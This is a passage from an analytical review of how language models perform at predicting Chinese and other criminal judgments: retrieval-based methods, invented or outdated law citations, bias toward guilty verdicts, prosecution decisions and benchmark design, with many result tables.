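| GLM-4-32B | 60.1 / 40.1 | 57.5 / 40.5 | 68.3 / 72.1 | 71.5 / 78.9 |
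| Qwen-Max | 76.4 / 67.9 | 78.8 / 64.5 | 83.3 / 85.0 | 82.0 / 86.9 |
| *Qwen3-8B with retrieval* | | | | |
| Basic agentic retrieval | 58.2 / 35.3 | 62.9 / 44.8 | 75.9 / 79.7 | 72.2 / 80.1 |
| Search-o1 | 67.7 / 59.0 | 63.6 / 46.3 | 75.4 / 81.3 | 70.5 / 80.3 |
| PLJP | 69.0 / 59.9 | 67.1 / 57.9 | 70.9 / 71.5 | 62.0 / 64.5 |
| GLARE | 76.1 / 68.2 | 76.9 / 63.2 | 82.1 / 83.0 | 82.9 / 85.3 |
| *Qwen3-8B trained to search* | | | | |
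| Fine-tuning on successful attempts | 76.6 / 68.5 | 79.9 / 70.0 | 79.6 / 80.2 | 80.6 / 82.7 |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78.2 / 69.4 | 80.7 / 68.9 | 82.1 / 83.8 | 84.2 / 85.2 |
| SmartSearch | 78.3 / 69.5 | 81.1 / 67.3 | 82.3 / 84.0 | 85.2 / 87.3 |
| LegalEvolver | 79.4 / 71.9 | 82.1 / 70.7 | 84.4 / 85.1 | 85.7 / 87.6 |

On the single-defendant cases, Qwen3-8B's accuracy depended far more on how it used retrieval than on whether it had access to it. Basic agentic retrieval got only 13 more charges and 20 more articles right out of 1,000 than direct prompting. GLARE used the same four search tools and got 192 more charges and 160 more articles right than direct prompting.

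With GLARE, the small model performed about as well as BERT and as Qwen-Max without retrieval. The three scored within 0.3 points of one another on single-defendant charges, a difference of three cases. On articles, Qwen-Max was slightly better than GLARE in single-defendant cases and slightly worse in the other cases. A developer could therefore get similar accuracy from a stronger model with a plain prompt, without building a case database. Yang and colleagues did not test Qwen-Max with retrieval, so it is unclear whether combining the two would raise accuracy further.

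The past cases come from China Judgments Online, which is also the source of CAIL2018. Unless the researchers removed the test cases, a search could return the case the model was trying to decide, along with its charge. The paper does not mention removing them. The small gain from basic retrieval suggests this rarely happened, at least with simple queries.

The macro-F1 scores for direct prompting on CAIL2018 are strangely low compared with accuracy. Qwen3-8B has an accuracy of 56.9% on charges but a macro-F1 of only 34.6, although every charge should be about equally common. Inexact charge names in the model's output may be part of the reason. If the scoring program treats each unknown name as a new label, every such name adds an F1 of zero to the average. Some of GLARE's benefit could then come from supplying the official charge names.

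### Where PLJP loses to a plain prompt

PLJP did better than direct prompting in single-defendant cases but worse in multi-defendant cases, where its accuracy was 70.9% on charges and 62.0% on articles, compared with 73.6% and 67.5% for Qwen3-8B alone. It also scored below all four trained classifiers on every accuracy measure in the table. If its labels came from a classifier about as good as these, adding a language model lowered accuracy.

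Yang and colleagues don't explain this result, but PLJP's design is a likely reason. PLJP proposes three labels for a case and finds one past case for each, which suits a single defendant with a single charge. In a case with ten defendants, some may have committed the main crime while others hid the proceeds or took part in a different incident. Three labels might not cover all the charges, and the most similar past case may resemble the events as a whole but not a particular defendant's part in them.

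The gap between PLJP's scores here and the 95% in its original test also shows how much such results depend on test conditions. The original test used a different language model and only 42 charges.

### A borrowed phone and two queries

When the model writes its own searches, a bad query can keep the right law out of the prompt, just as a short list can. Yang and colleagues give the example of a defendant who borrows someone's phone and runs off with it, which could be theft or fraud. In both, the defendant ends up with another person's property, but a fraud victim intends to give it up because of a deception. The phone's owner may have meant only to let the defendant make a call, which points to theft.

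"Elements of the crime of fraud" is a poor query for this case because it assumes the answer and leaves out the facts. The search will return a general account of fraud. Since the defendant did deceive the owner, the model may well find that the case fits, and nothing in the results would prompt it to consider theft.

The better query in the paper describes the taking of a borrowed phone, asks whether the victim "disposed of property", and names both theft and fraud. This makes the search more likely to find a passage on what distinguishes the two crimes. The query would also help if the model's first guess were wrong, because the same passage could support either charge.

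Yang and colleagues found three common faults in the queries of failed attempts:

- The query contains only a charge name, an article number or general legal terms.
- It omits a fact that would distinguish one charge from another.
- It stays with a wrong charge from an earlier step, even after the results should have raised doubts.

The third fault is hard to fix by running the model again. Once the model had settled on a charge, its searches kept returning to that charge, and sampling with more randomness hardly changed which charge it examined. In the recall formula, this is a shortlist of one. GLARE expands the list of charges to prevent this, but removing that step in GLARE's own test lowered charge accuracy by only 0.1 points, possibly because the retrieved past cases had already brought in other charges.

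### Training a model to write better queries

LegalEvolver trains Qwen3-8B to avoid these faults. The researchers let the model attempt each training case several times. They also rewrote some of its queries partway through an attempt and let it continue from there. They then fine-tuned the model on the attempts that ended with the right article, charge and prison term.

Next, they had a larger model compare successful and failed attempts at the same case and write criteria for a good query. One criterion for a sentencing search might be that the query includes the charge, the amount of money and any mitigating circumstances. They tested the criteria on a separate set of comparisons and kept only those under which queries from the better attempts scored higher.

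The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on cases and training reinforces the attempts with the highest reward:

$$R=\lambda_o R_{\text{outcome}}+\lambda_f R_{\text{format}}+\lambda_r R_{\text{rubric}}$$

The first term rewards correct predictions, the second rewards valid searches and answers, and the third is the average score of the model's queries. The $\lambda$ values set the weight of each term. A model that writes good queries but predicts the wrong charge therefore still gets some reward. After each round, the researchers revise the criteria using the model's newest attempts.

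LegalEvolver had the highest accuracy and macro-F1 in every column of the table, but most of its improvement came from the first training stage. Fine-tuning on successful attempts raised charge accuracy on CAIL2018 from 56.9% to 76.6%. Reinforcement learning without the query criteria raised it to 78.2%, and LegalEvolver, which uses the criteria, reached 79.4%. With the criteria, the model therefore got about 12 more cases right per 1,000. Some of that difference could be chance, although LegalEvolver outperformed standard reinforcement learning in all four columns.

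LegalEvolver beat BERT by three points on charges and 1.5 points on articles in single-defendant cases, and by about five and four points in cases with several defendants. The single-defendant lead is modest for a system that needs labelled cases for training, a searchable collection of past cases and up to ten searches for each new case.

There is less evidence that better queries caused the improvement. Yang and colleagues had three language models rate each method's queries on 300 cases from each dataset, and LegalEvolver came first on all four measures, including whether the queries considered other charges. But its training had rewarded similar qualities, also as judged by a language model. More direct evidence comes from 11,701 pairs the researchers collected in which an attempt ended better after they changed one query. Some of those attempts might have improved on a second try with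 the old query, so a test would need to repeat both versions to separate the effect of the new query from that of trying again.

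## Law articles that are invented, inapplicable or out of date

An accuracy score counts all wrong law articles the same way, but a developer needs to know how an answer went wrong, because putting the text of the law in the prompt prevents some mistakes better than others.

A model can invent an article. Article 490 of China's Criminal Law would be an invention, because the code ends at Article 452.

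A model can also cite a real article that does not apply. For example, it might cite Article 385, which covers bribe-taking by officials, for Gong, the company manager. A reader could easily miss this mistake because the article exists and describes most of what Gong did.

Finally, a model can apply an outdated version of an article. Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026), in *Asking For An Old Friend*, give the example of a German tenant who objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Section 574b of the German Civil Code required a signed letter until the end of 2024, but since January 2025 an email has been enough. A model that had learned the old text would therefore call the objection invalid. The section number is the same in both versions, so a test that scores only article numbers would miss this mistake.

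### Citations in Taiwanese criminal cases

*TW-LegalBench* (Chen, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) counts invented and inapplicable citations separately. Its test set comes from 14,325 criminal judgments that Taiwanese trial courts issued between 2013 and 2024. It contains 535 cases, five from each of the 107 offence categories that had at least ten.

The zero-shot prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning. Each model received the facts and had to write the applicable provisions, the reasoning and the ruling. It was given no statute text or list of articles to choose from. A program then extracted the citations from the model's answer and from the real judgment.

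| Share of citations (%) | Correct | Non-existent | Real but inapplicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.7 | 24.1 | 70.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.9 | 12.3 | 83.8 |
| GPT-5 | 2.6 | 15.5 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 2.0 | 24.3 | 73.7 |
| Llama-Taiwan-8B | 9.9 | 15.1 | 75.0 |
| Breeze-7B | 2.6 | 13.8 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 2.4 | 16.8 | 80.7 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 1.1 | 12.2 | 86.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.6 | 15.8 | 83.6 |
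| gpt-oss-20b | 0.4 | 28.3 | 71.3 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B | 0.3 | 18.7 | 81.0 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.3 | 9.9 | 89.8 |

Every model cited real but inapplicable provisions far more often than invented ones. Llama-Taiwan-8B, a small model trained on Taiwanese text, had the best score, 9.9%.

Chen and colleagues attribute Llama-Taiwan's citation score to memorised court judgments, and warn that the training data of any of the models may include test cases, because Taiwan publishes its judgments. Llama-Taiwan probably doesn't understand the law better than Claude does. On *TW-LegalBench*'s multiple-choice questions about criminal law, which come from official examinations, it got 47.0% right and Claude got 82.6%.

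### Why the scores are so low

Claude's examination score is hard to reconcile with its being wrong about the law 94% of the time. So are its predicted prison terms, which were within three months of the court's in about half the cases. The way Chen and colleagues score citations partly explains the discrepancy.

Chen and colleagues' program extracts the article number, paragraph, subparagraph and item from each citation. Article 321 of Taiwan's Criminal Code, for example, covers aggravated theft, and its paragraph 1, subparagraph 3 applies to a thief who carries a weapon. If a model cited only "Article 321" in such a case, the article would be correct, but the citation would not exactly match the court's. If it added a subparagraph that the article does not have, this could be counted as inventing a provision. Chen and colleagues do not explain how they treat partial matches.

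This might explain why gpt-oss-120b had the fewest non-existent citations but almost no correct ones. A model that gives only the article number seldom cites a provision that doesn't exist, but it also seldom matches a more detailed citation. Claude may have given more detail, which would produce more exact matches and more non-existent citations. The smaller gpt-oss-20b does not fit this pattern, since it did badly on both measures.

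A judgment cites many provisions besides the one that defines the crime, and to match them a model has to predict which ones the court chose to mention.

The three percentages for each model add up to about 100, so they appear to be shares of all the citations the model made. If so, leaving out a provision does not lower a model's score, but adding one that the court did not cite does. Suppose a model correctly cited the provision defining the crime in all 535 cases, but each time added nine others that did not match. It would score 10% here and 100% on CAIL-small, where the task is to give one article per case.

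Claude's 5.7% therefore can't be compared with GPT-4's 61.8% on CAIL-small, where the model had to find one article among about a hundred, with the help of a shortlist, and didn't have to identify the paragraph within it. The *LawBench* article scores aren't comparable either, because the prompt names the charge.

*ChJGBench* provides a closer comparison, because it also takes its correct answers from whole judgments and also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had an F1 of 0.677 on the criminal cases. It reduces each citation to a standard name for the statute and the article number. Scoring is unlikely to explain the whole difference. The *ChJGBench* prompts contained solved examples and more of the judgment, and the models may know mainland Chinese law better than Taiwanese law.

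### Thirteen commercial models on Chinese cases

In September 2024, researchers asked 13 commercial models to cite the law for 215 Chinese cases (110 criminal, 82 civil and 23 administrative). They had left out complex cases and those that depended on disputed points of law. Ten law graduates who had passed China's legal qualification exam annotated the cases. For this task, they copied the correct articles from the part of each case report that lists the relevant law.

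The model was prompted to act as a legal professional in China and to list each law's title, article number and clause number, without quoting the text. The prompt included one made-up citation to show the format, but no solved case.

GPT-4o did best, with an F1 of 0.358. Doubao, DeepSeek and Qwen came next, and most of the others were below 0.30. ChatLaw, a model built for Chinese law, scored 0.157. These scores combine all three kinds of case and do not separate invented articles from inapplicable ones. F1 also penalizes a model for leaving out articles, which the Taiwanese score does not appear to do, so 0.358 and 5.7% measure different things. Still, the result suggests that models of that period had trouble matching a court's list of articles even in fairly simple mainland cases.

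The researchers labelled 100 further cases by hand and trained a model on them. That model then wrote answers for a larger pool of unlabelled cases, and GPT-3.5 filtered out unreasonable questions and answers, leaving 1,921 cases. Training on these raised the F1 of Baichuan, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 0.197 to 0.681, almost twice GPT-4o's score.

That gain may be somewhat overstated. The researchers kept the 100 hand-labelled cases separate from the test cases, but they do not say whether they did the same for the larger pool, which came from the same database. The direction of the effect matches the results for Llama-Taiwan and the LegalOne models. A modest number of judgments can be enough for models to learn which provisions courts usually cite, though ChatLaw's score shows that legal training does not guarantee this.

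### When the law changes

Statutes change often enough to matter for any test built from old judgments. *NitiBench+* (2026) found that 50.7% of 156,650 Thai court decisions cited a provision since amended or repealed. The share was 67.1% for Supreme Court decisions.

*LawShift* (Han, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether systems that predict Chinese criminal judgments adjust to revisions to law articles. The paper divides an article into six parts: the person who commits the crime, the act, its object, the objective conditions, the subjective conditions such as intent, and the sentence. It defines 31 types of revision, which widen or narrow the article's scope, add or remove a condition, or change the sentence. For each type, the data files contain the original and revised articles with matching cases.

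Few courts have decided cases under a newly revised article, so there may be no real judgments to compare a model's output with. Han and colleagues instead use metamorphic testing, which checks whether an output changes as it should when the input changes. For example, if a revision extended Article 163 to unpaid volunteers at a company, the researcher would edit the facts of a case so that the person taking the bribe was a volunteer. The article should then apply under the revised law but not under the old one, and a model passes if its answer matches.

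The five systems tested were reliable when a revision to the law should have left the answer unchanged, but struggled when it should have changed the answer. Their reliability on unchanged answers means little, because a system that ignored the revision could pass those tests. Language models adapted better than the other systems only when the revision changed the sentence for a crime, which does not affect the charge or the article number.

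All the systems also did better when a change was explicit than when the researchers rephrased it so that it was only implied. Han and colleagues suspect that the models match keywords. In the example above, a model might match "volunteer" in the revised article to the same word in the facts, but miss a man who "helped out at the company without pay".

Han and colleagues conclude that how well a system adapts depends heavily on its design. A language model can take a revised article as input without retraining, but the results suggest that it often fails to follow the revised text.

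### Newer is not always right

Courts often have to apply old law, so a model needs more than the current text. Prior and colleagues describe a German police officer who ordered a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. That was unlawful at the time. An amendment that took effect in August 2017 lets the police order such samples themselves, so a model using the current text would wrongly classify the officer's order as lawful.

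In *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this error on Chinese civil cases. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but a court deciding a case in 2023 may still have to apply the old Contract Law to a guarantee from 2016. Huang and colleagues collected 51,956 judgments from 2022 to 2024, half under the old law and half under the new. They tested nine models on samples of 100 cases from each half, and repeated this four times. A citation counted as correct only if both the provision and its version were right.

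With reasoning on, all nine models scored above 0.70 on the new-law cases and below 0.25 on the old-law cases. Each model made between 69% and 94% of its errors by citing the Civil Code where an older statute applied.

The models seem to apply the wrong version of a law mainly because they don't check whether an older one applies, rather than because they lack knowledge of it. In tests by Huang and colleagues, they correctly identified which of two statutes a provision came from 88% to 100% of the time. A short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the law applied retroactively also improved scores on old-law cases, although it gave no rule for choosing a version. GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.237 to 0.416 at high reasoning effort, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from about 0.13 to 0.50 at medium effort. Claude Opus 4.6's rose only from 0.014 to 0.113 at maximum effort.

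These percentages may not carry over to criminal cases, which follow a different rule. Under Article 12 of China's Criminal Law, a court generally applies the law in force at the time of the act, but it uses the newer law if that law is more lenient. A 2021 amendment added a possible life sentence to Article 163, so Gong could not have received one for bribes he took in 2006 and 2007. Had the amendment lowered the penalty, a court trying him afterwards would have used the new version, so a model has to compare the two versions as well as the dates.

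### What the statute text can cure

Invented articles are the easiest to deal with. If the prompt contains the articles the model must choose from, a program can reject any other article number. Without retrieval, a developer can still check each citation against a list of existing provisions.

Most of the remaining citations would still be wrong if the invented ones were removed. Deleting every non-existent citation from Claude's answers in *TW-LegalBench* would leave 75.9% of its citations and raise its accuracy from 5.7% to 7.5%. GPT-5.2's accuracy would rise from 3.9% to 4.4%. A model that saw the text of the law might do better, because it could replace an invented article with the right one.

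Supplying the current text also fixes most, but not all, of the problem with amendments made after a model's training. *BLT* (2023) made a small but important change to a passage of the United States Code, put the changed version in the prompt and asked the model to return it. Claude 2.1 returned the original wording in 17 of 1,000 attempts, apparently from memory. The model is obsolete and the error was rare, but a lawyer who had pasted in the new law would have little reason to suspect it.

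Old cases need the version of the law that was in force when the events happened. Prior and colleagues built two retrieval systems that extract the date of the events from the question and then search only the versions in force on that date. On 312 questions about German law, both systems gave much better answers than the models alone, on both recent and historical questions. Ordinary web search gave uneven results and tended to favour the newest law on historical questions.

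A date filter works only if the system picks the right date. Huang and colleagues point out that a case can span several events, and that the model must decide which one is legally decisive and whether an exception allows the newer law to apply. In a criminal case under Article 12, the search would have to return both the version in force at the time of the act and the current one for the model to compare.

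Citing a real but wrong article is the hardest error to fix by giving the model the text of the law. The text helps when the model identifies the crime correctly but gives the wrong article number, as when GPT-3 cited the fraud article for a robbery. It helps less when the model misapplies the law to the facts, as ChatGPT did when it was given one definition at a time and found most defendants guilty of too many crimes.

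Sometimes the missing information is a fact of the case, and adding more articles to the prompt will not supply it. For example, the fact description may leave out who owned Gong's company, which could decide whether he counts as an official.

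## Errors about whether a defendant is guilty at all

If a defendant committed no crime, a prompt that asks which charge applies has no right answer. A model could reply that no charge applies, but a prompt that lists 119 charges and asks for the most relevant one does not encourage that answer. Most of the prompts described so far are of this kind.

Tests on CAIL2018 can't show how often a model predicts guilt for defendants who were acquitted, because its cases ended in convictions. Acquittals are very rare in China. Lu and colleagues cite official statistics and empirical studies that put the acquittal rate in public prosecutions below 0.1% since 2010. At that rate, a random sample of 2.7 million judgments would include fewer than 2,700 acquittals, and a model that predicted guilt in every case would be wrong about guilt less than 0.1% of the time.

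The fact descriptions also favour conviction, because courts write them after reaching a decision and use words such as "secretly stole" in Yan's case.

### A fight beside a car

*OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) describes a South Korean case that ended in an acquittal. On 11 June 2011, a driver and his passenger argued, and the driver stopped the car at the passenger's request. The passenger kicked the door as he got out. When the driver asked why, the passenger, who was stronger, punched him in the eye and chest. The driver grappled with him to restrain him, and they fell. The passenger hit his head on the ground and died days later.

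A model asked for the charge would have good reason to answer "intentional injury". The driver deliberately used force on another person, who died as a result. To see why he is innocent, it helps to separate three questions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Guilt*, take them from a theory of criminal law that courts apply in Germany, Japan and China:

1. Does the conduct fit the definition of a crime? Here it does, since the driver used force and the passenger suffered a fatal injury.
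2. Was the conduct unlawful? Self-defence can justify it, as can necessity, which means causing harm to avert a danger. The passenger was attacking the driver, so the driver's use of force was lawful.
3. Is the person culpable? A young child or a person with a severe mental illness may not be. The question does not arise for the driver, because the second answer already clears him.

Charge prediction covers only the first question, and the second can depend on a small detail. Article 20 of China's Criminal Law protects people who defend themselves, but not if they clearly exceed what is necessary and cause serious harm. If the driver had kept hitting the passenger on the ground, he might well have been guilty.

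### Adding innocent defendants to old cases

Zhang and colleagues used the same CAIL2018 cases as Shui and colleagues to build a dataset that includes innocent outcomes. They left half of the cases unchanged and had a language model rewrite the other half to make the defendant innocent. The model received the relevant law and changed only the sentences that bore on guilt.

Three fifths of the rewritten cases fail the first step, one fifth fail the second, and one fifth fail the third. Illegal logging is a crime only if it involves at least 10 cubic metres of timber, so in one case the model reduced the amount to 3. In other cases it added an attack on the defendant or made the defendant too young to be criminally responsible. The researchers then had the model check its own work, and five annotators inspected and corrected samples over five rounds.

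Their zero-shot method asks the model three separate questions: what the charge is, whether the defendant acted in self-defence or out of necessity, and whether age, disability or mental illness excludes responsibility. The system returns the charge unless the model answers yes to the second or third question. A model with ChatGPT's tendency in the 2023 yes-or-no test would therefore acquit too many people.

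The table gives results for Qwen2-7B and DISC-LawLLM, a model trained for Chinese law. Zhang and colleagues made 80 test cases in the same way from LeCaRD, a separate collection.

| | CAIL2018: accuracy (%) | CAIL2018: F1 | LeCaRD: accuracy (%) | LeCaRD: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISC-LawLLM | 30.5 | 29.5 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| Qwen2, plain question | 29.8 | 27.1 | 22.5 | 21.6 |
| Qwen2, told to consider innocence | 35.2 | 29.1 | 26.3 | 21.1 |
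| Qwen2, three questions | 50.7 | 32.7 | 42.5 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2, trained to answer directly | 82.7 | 60.6 | 52.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2, trained on the three questions | 87.0 | 67.4 | 56.3 | 20.2 |

DISC-LawLLM, whose training data contained only convictions, named the right charge for 61.1% of the guilty defendants but acquitted none of the innocent ones.

The three questions raised Qwen2's accuracy by 21 points without any training, but half of the test defendants are innocent, so a program that always answered "innocent" would be 50% accurate. Always answering "innocent" would not raise F1 much, and Qwen2's F1 rose by less than six points.

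Training worked very well on new cases from CAIL2018. But on LeCaRD, the best trained model was only six points more accurate than the always-innocent program, and its F1 was lower than that of the untrained model with three questions. This pattern would arise if training had made the model answer "innocent" more often without making it much better at telling who was innocent. With only 80 cases, the scores are imprecise.

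### Innocence written by a machine

Weaknesses in the rewritten cases help explain this. Zhang and colleagues found that the language model sometimes treated a fracture as a minor injury, which the annotators had to correct. The dataset's design also contains a more basic mistake, because it counts defendants as innocent if they are deaf, mute or blind. Under Article 19 of the Criminal Law, a defendant who is deaf and mute, or blind, is still guilty, though a court may reduce or waive the punishment.

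Jeong and Lee give a rewritten case that is hard to believe. A man named Chang chokes his wife until she stops reacting, to keep her from jumping off a building. He thinks she is asleep and locks her in, worried that someone might come in and hurt her. She dies, and the case is labeled "innocent". A model trained on many stories like this could learn to predict "innocent" whenever the text contains an odd excuse.

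To test this, Jeong and Lee collected 3,412 real judgments from South Korean trial courts, 2,121 of them acquittals. They ran a model trained on Zhang and colleagues' data, which labeled 9.3% of innocent defendants guilty in the rewritten CAIL2018 cases, 47.6% in rewritten cases from another Chinese collection, and 82.9% in the real acquittals. It labeled only 49.9% of the guilty Korean defendants guilty, a lower rate than for the innocent ones.

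The Korean test differed in country as well as in where the innocent cases came from, so the drop is not all due to machine-written text. Some acquittals may also be impossible to predict from the input, which describes the facts as the prosecution charged them. If a court acquitted because the prosecution couldn't prove those facts, the description may contain no sign of it.

General-purpose models without special training also classified most of the innocent Korean defendants as guilty. With a prompt that went through the three steps, the rate was 59.7% for GPT-4.1 mini and 76.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

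To reduce these errors, Jeong and Lee have the model make a first judgment at each step, write a defence lawyer's objections to it, and then decide again. With Qwen2.5-7B, this cut wrongful convictions from 1,792 to 354 but raised wrongful acquittals from 129 to 404. GPT-4.1 mini still convicted 58.5% of the innocent defendants, and Llama-3.1-8B convicted more of them than it did without this procedure.

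The Qwen result looks good on this dataset, where most defendants are innocent. In a court that tried 990 guilty people and 10 innocent ones, at the same error rates, the lawyer's objections would prevent the conviction of about seven innocent people but also lead to the acquittal of about 210 more guilty ones.

### Cases that prosecutors drop

Lu and colleagues avoided machine-written examples of innocence by using an earlier stage, when Chinese prosecutors decide whether to bring a case to court. They collected 4,630 published decisions from 2014 to 2026, covering 190 charges. Each decision has one of four outcomes: the prosecutor brings the case, drops it for lack of evidence, drops it because the suspect is not criminally liable, or finds the suspect guilty but waives prosecution because punishment is unnecessary.

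The models received the facts, a list of the evidence, and information about the suspect and the procedure. Legal experts removed phrases that revealed the decision. The table shows zero-shot F1 scores.

| | Prosecute | Insufficient evidence | Not liable | Punishment unnecessary | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.9 | 82.8 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 89.5 | 73.5 | 61.0 | 45.2 | 67.3 |
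| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.7 | 66.7 | 58.1 | 44.0 | 64.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.7 | 72.1 | 35.1 | 42.4 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 87.0 | 55.8 | 40.6 | 38.2 | 55.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.3 | 62.5 | 30.2 | 31.9 | 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 91.2 | 2.0 | 15.8 | 11.5 | 30.1 |

The five strongest models scored 12 to 18 points lower here than on CAIL2018 charges, even though they had to choose among only four outcomes. They were good at recognising cases that went to court, which is the most common outcome. Among the reasons for dropping a case, insufficient evidence was the easiest to recognise. The procedural information may have helped, because it can show that police had to investigate again, which happens before prosecutors drop a case for lack of evidence.

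Gemini's mistakes show how an error about the law can lead to an error about guilt. A village officer had falsified land-compensation records worth 47,550 yuan. Gemini treated him as a state official, for whom embezzlement becomes a crime at 30,000 yuan. The prosecutors decided that this work did not make him an official, so the threshold was 60,000 yuan and he had committed no crime. In Gong's case, the same question affected only which bribery article applied.

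In another case, a driver who caused a fatal accident surrendered, compensated the victim's family and obtained their forgiveness. Gemini treated the surrender, compensation and forgiveness as reasons for a lighter sentence, while the prosecutors treated them as reasons not to prosecute.

Legal training can make this worse. DISC-LawLLM's F1 was below 10 for each of the three reasons to drop a case, while a general-purpose model of the same size scored between 20 and 30. LegalOne's 8-billion-parameter model, however, had a macro-F1 of 53.9, against 45.5 for the standard Qwen3-8B, so the effect depends on the training.

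Simply adding dropped cases to the training data did not help either. Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on data in which 55% of cases lacked evidence, and the model mostly learned to give that answer more often. It identified 91% of the test cases that lacked evidence, up from 24%, but only 8% of the cases it labeled this way were correct, down from 64%.

### Finding errors in finished judgments

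A court might instead write the judgment itself and use a model to check it. In *AR-BENCH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 8,700 Chinese criminal judgments, some of which they had altered to include a wrong or missing charge, or a prison term or fine that broke the rules. The model had to detect any error in a judgment, identify its type, and correct it.

| Accuracy (%) | Detect | Classify | Correct |
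|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 92.0 | 94.8 | 74.1 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 92.3 | 93.9 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 87.5 | 91.8 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 86.4 | 89.4 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o | 81.1 | 89.5 | 61.9 |
| DISC-LawLLM | 26.3 | 39.9 | 31.3 |

Detecting an error was much easier than correcting it. The classification scores are too high, as Li and colleagues acknowledge, because they exclude answers that the scoring program could not read. Many of these answers came from models that had failed to find an error.

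The reported precision and recall imply that about one judgment in five contained an error, so a program that never reported an error would be right about 80% of the time. They also imply that Qwen3-Max found about 86% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 6.5% of the correct judgments. At those rates, if only 10 of every 1,000 judgments contained an error, the model would find eight or nine of them and flag about 64 correct ones.

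Real errors may be harder to find than these artificial ones. To create a wrong charge, the annotators replaced the court's reasoning and ruling with text from a similar case. In their example, they changed contract fraud to fraud, and the new text cites Article 25, on joint crimes, although there is only one defendant. A model could notice that mismatch without knowing how the two kinds of fraud differ. The original judgment in this example also mistakenly cites Article 244, on forced labour, instead of Article 224, on contract fraud.

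The study does not show whether checking is easier than predicting, because the language models did not also predict the outcomes of the same cases from the facts alone. LADAN, the predecessor of Xu and colleagues' classifier, did predict the charges, with 93.7% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 52.4. For common charges, a court could therefore run a classifier and review judgments that differ from its predictions.

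Qwen3-Max's accuracy at finding errors fell from 97.1% to 95.8% when it received the text of the relevant law articles as well as the court's correct reasoning.

*AR-BENCH* contains no wrongful convictions. The defendant in every altered judgment is guilty of some offence, so a model could score well on the benchmark and still fail to detect that a convicted person had acted in self-defence.

### Wording, repeated runs and personal characteristics

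*Do Charge Prediction Models Learn Legal Theory?* (2022) tested trained classifiers by editing the facts of cases so that the original charge no longer applied. When the edits turned a theft into a robbery, the classifiers still predicted theft more than half the time. When the edits used the common phrase "armed with a knife", the classifiers kept the original charge in only 14.5% of cases. They seem to have learned typical phrases for robbery better than its definition.

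The best evidence on how prompt wording affects general-purpose models comes from predictions of guilt or prosecution, not the choice of charge. Lu and colleagues added legal definitions of the four outcomes to their prompt and ran it eight times on 100 cases. Macro-F1 rose from 58.1 to 66.2 for Claude Opus 4.6 but fell from 70.6 to 63.6 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When Jeong and Lee made the defence lawyer's instructions milder, the share of innocent defendants whom Qwen2.5 convicted rose from 16.7% to 58.8%.

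Repeating the same prompt had a smaller effect on the overall score. Lu and colleagues' standard errors imply that macro-F1 typically varied by 1.4 to 2.6 points between runs with the plain prompt. Individual suspects could still get different answers between runs, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the overall score. Counting how often the answers to each case agree, as Shui and colleagues did for charges, would show whether this happened.

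A defendant's personal characteristics could also affect whether a model finds them guilty. In *Judge AI* (2026), GPT decided whether to affirm a conviction on appeal. The researchers varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported the conviction. Precedent had a significant effect on GPT's decisions, but sympathy did not. This is reassuring, but the result may not extend to characteristics such as sex or ethnicity, and it does not rule out a small effect of sympathy.

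*LLMs on Trial* (2025) lists traits that would suit a test on charges, including the defendant's gender, ethnicity, age, religion and wealth. A researcher could change one trait at a time, for example wealth from "penniless" to a million in savings, and count how often the predicted charge changes. Predicted sentences would need a separate count, because a model could name the same charge for rich and poor defendants and still predict longer terms for the poor ones.

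### What the errors would cost

Jeong and Lee consider a wrongful conviction worse than a wrongful acquittal, because a court can correct the acquittal later but cannot undo the conviction. How to weigh the two errors also depends on who uses the model's output. A defence lawyer looking for arguments can tolerate many false suggestions of self-defence, since rejecting one may take a few minutes. A court that relied on the same suggestions would release many guilty people.

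| Error | Cost to the defendant | Cost to a lawyer | Cost to a court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names a charge for an innocent person | May plead guilty to lawful conduct | May overlook a complete defence | May convict an innocent person |
| Calls a guilty person innocent | May turn down a lenient offer | May build the case on a defence that fails | May release someone who goes on to harm others |
| Misses a reason to waive prosecution | Faces a trial and a criminal record | May not seek the victim's forgiveness in time | Hears a case that prosecutors could have dropped |
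| Flags a correct judgment | Waits longer for a final decision | May file a hopeless appeal | Spends time reviewing sound judgments |
| Changes the charge because of wording or a personal trait | May face a heavier charge than someone who did the same thing | Cannot rely on a single answer | Treats similar cases differently |

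## How test design changes the ranking of models

Whether a general-purpose model beats a trained classifier depends partly on which cases the researchers test. A classifier does best on the charges that were most common in its training data, so it scores higher when the test set has the same mix of cases as the courts. A balanced test set reduces this advantage because it gives rare charges as much weight as common ones.

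### One common charge and one rare one

Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 people convicted of taking bribes are officials and 50 are company employees. A classifier trained on such cases labels 98% of the officials correctly but only 40% of the employees, because it has seen so few of them. A language model without training cases gets 86% of the officials and 80% of the employees right. (These numbers are invented.)

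| | Natural mix (950 and 50) | Balanced mix (500 and 500) |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, accuracy | 95.1% | 69.0% |
| Language model, accuracy | 85.7% | 83.0% |
| Classifier, macro-F1 | 71.2 | 66.2 |
| Language model, macro-F1 | 63.9 | 83.0 |

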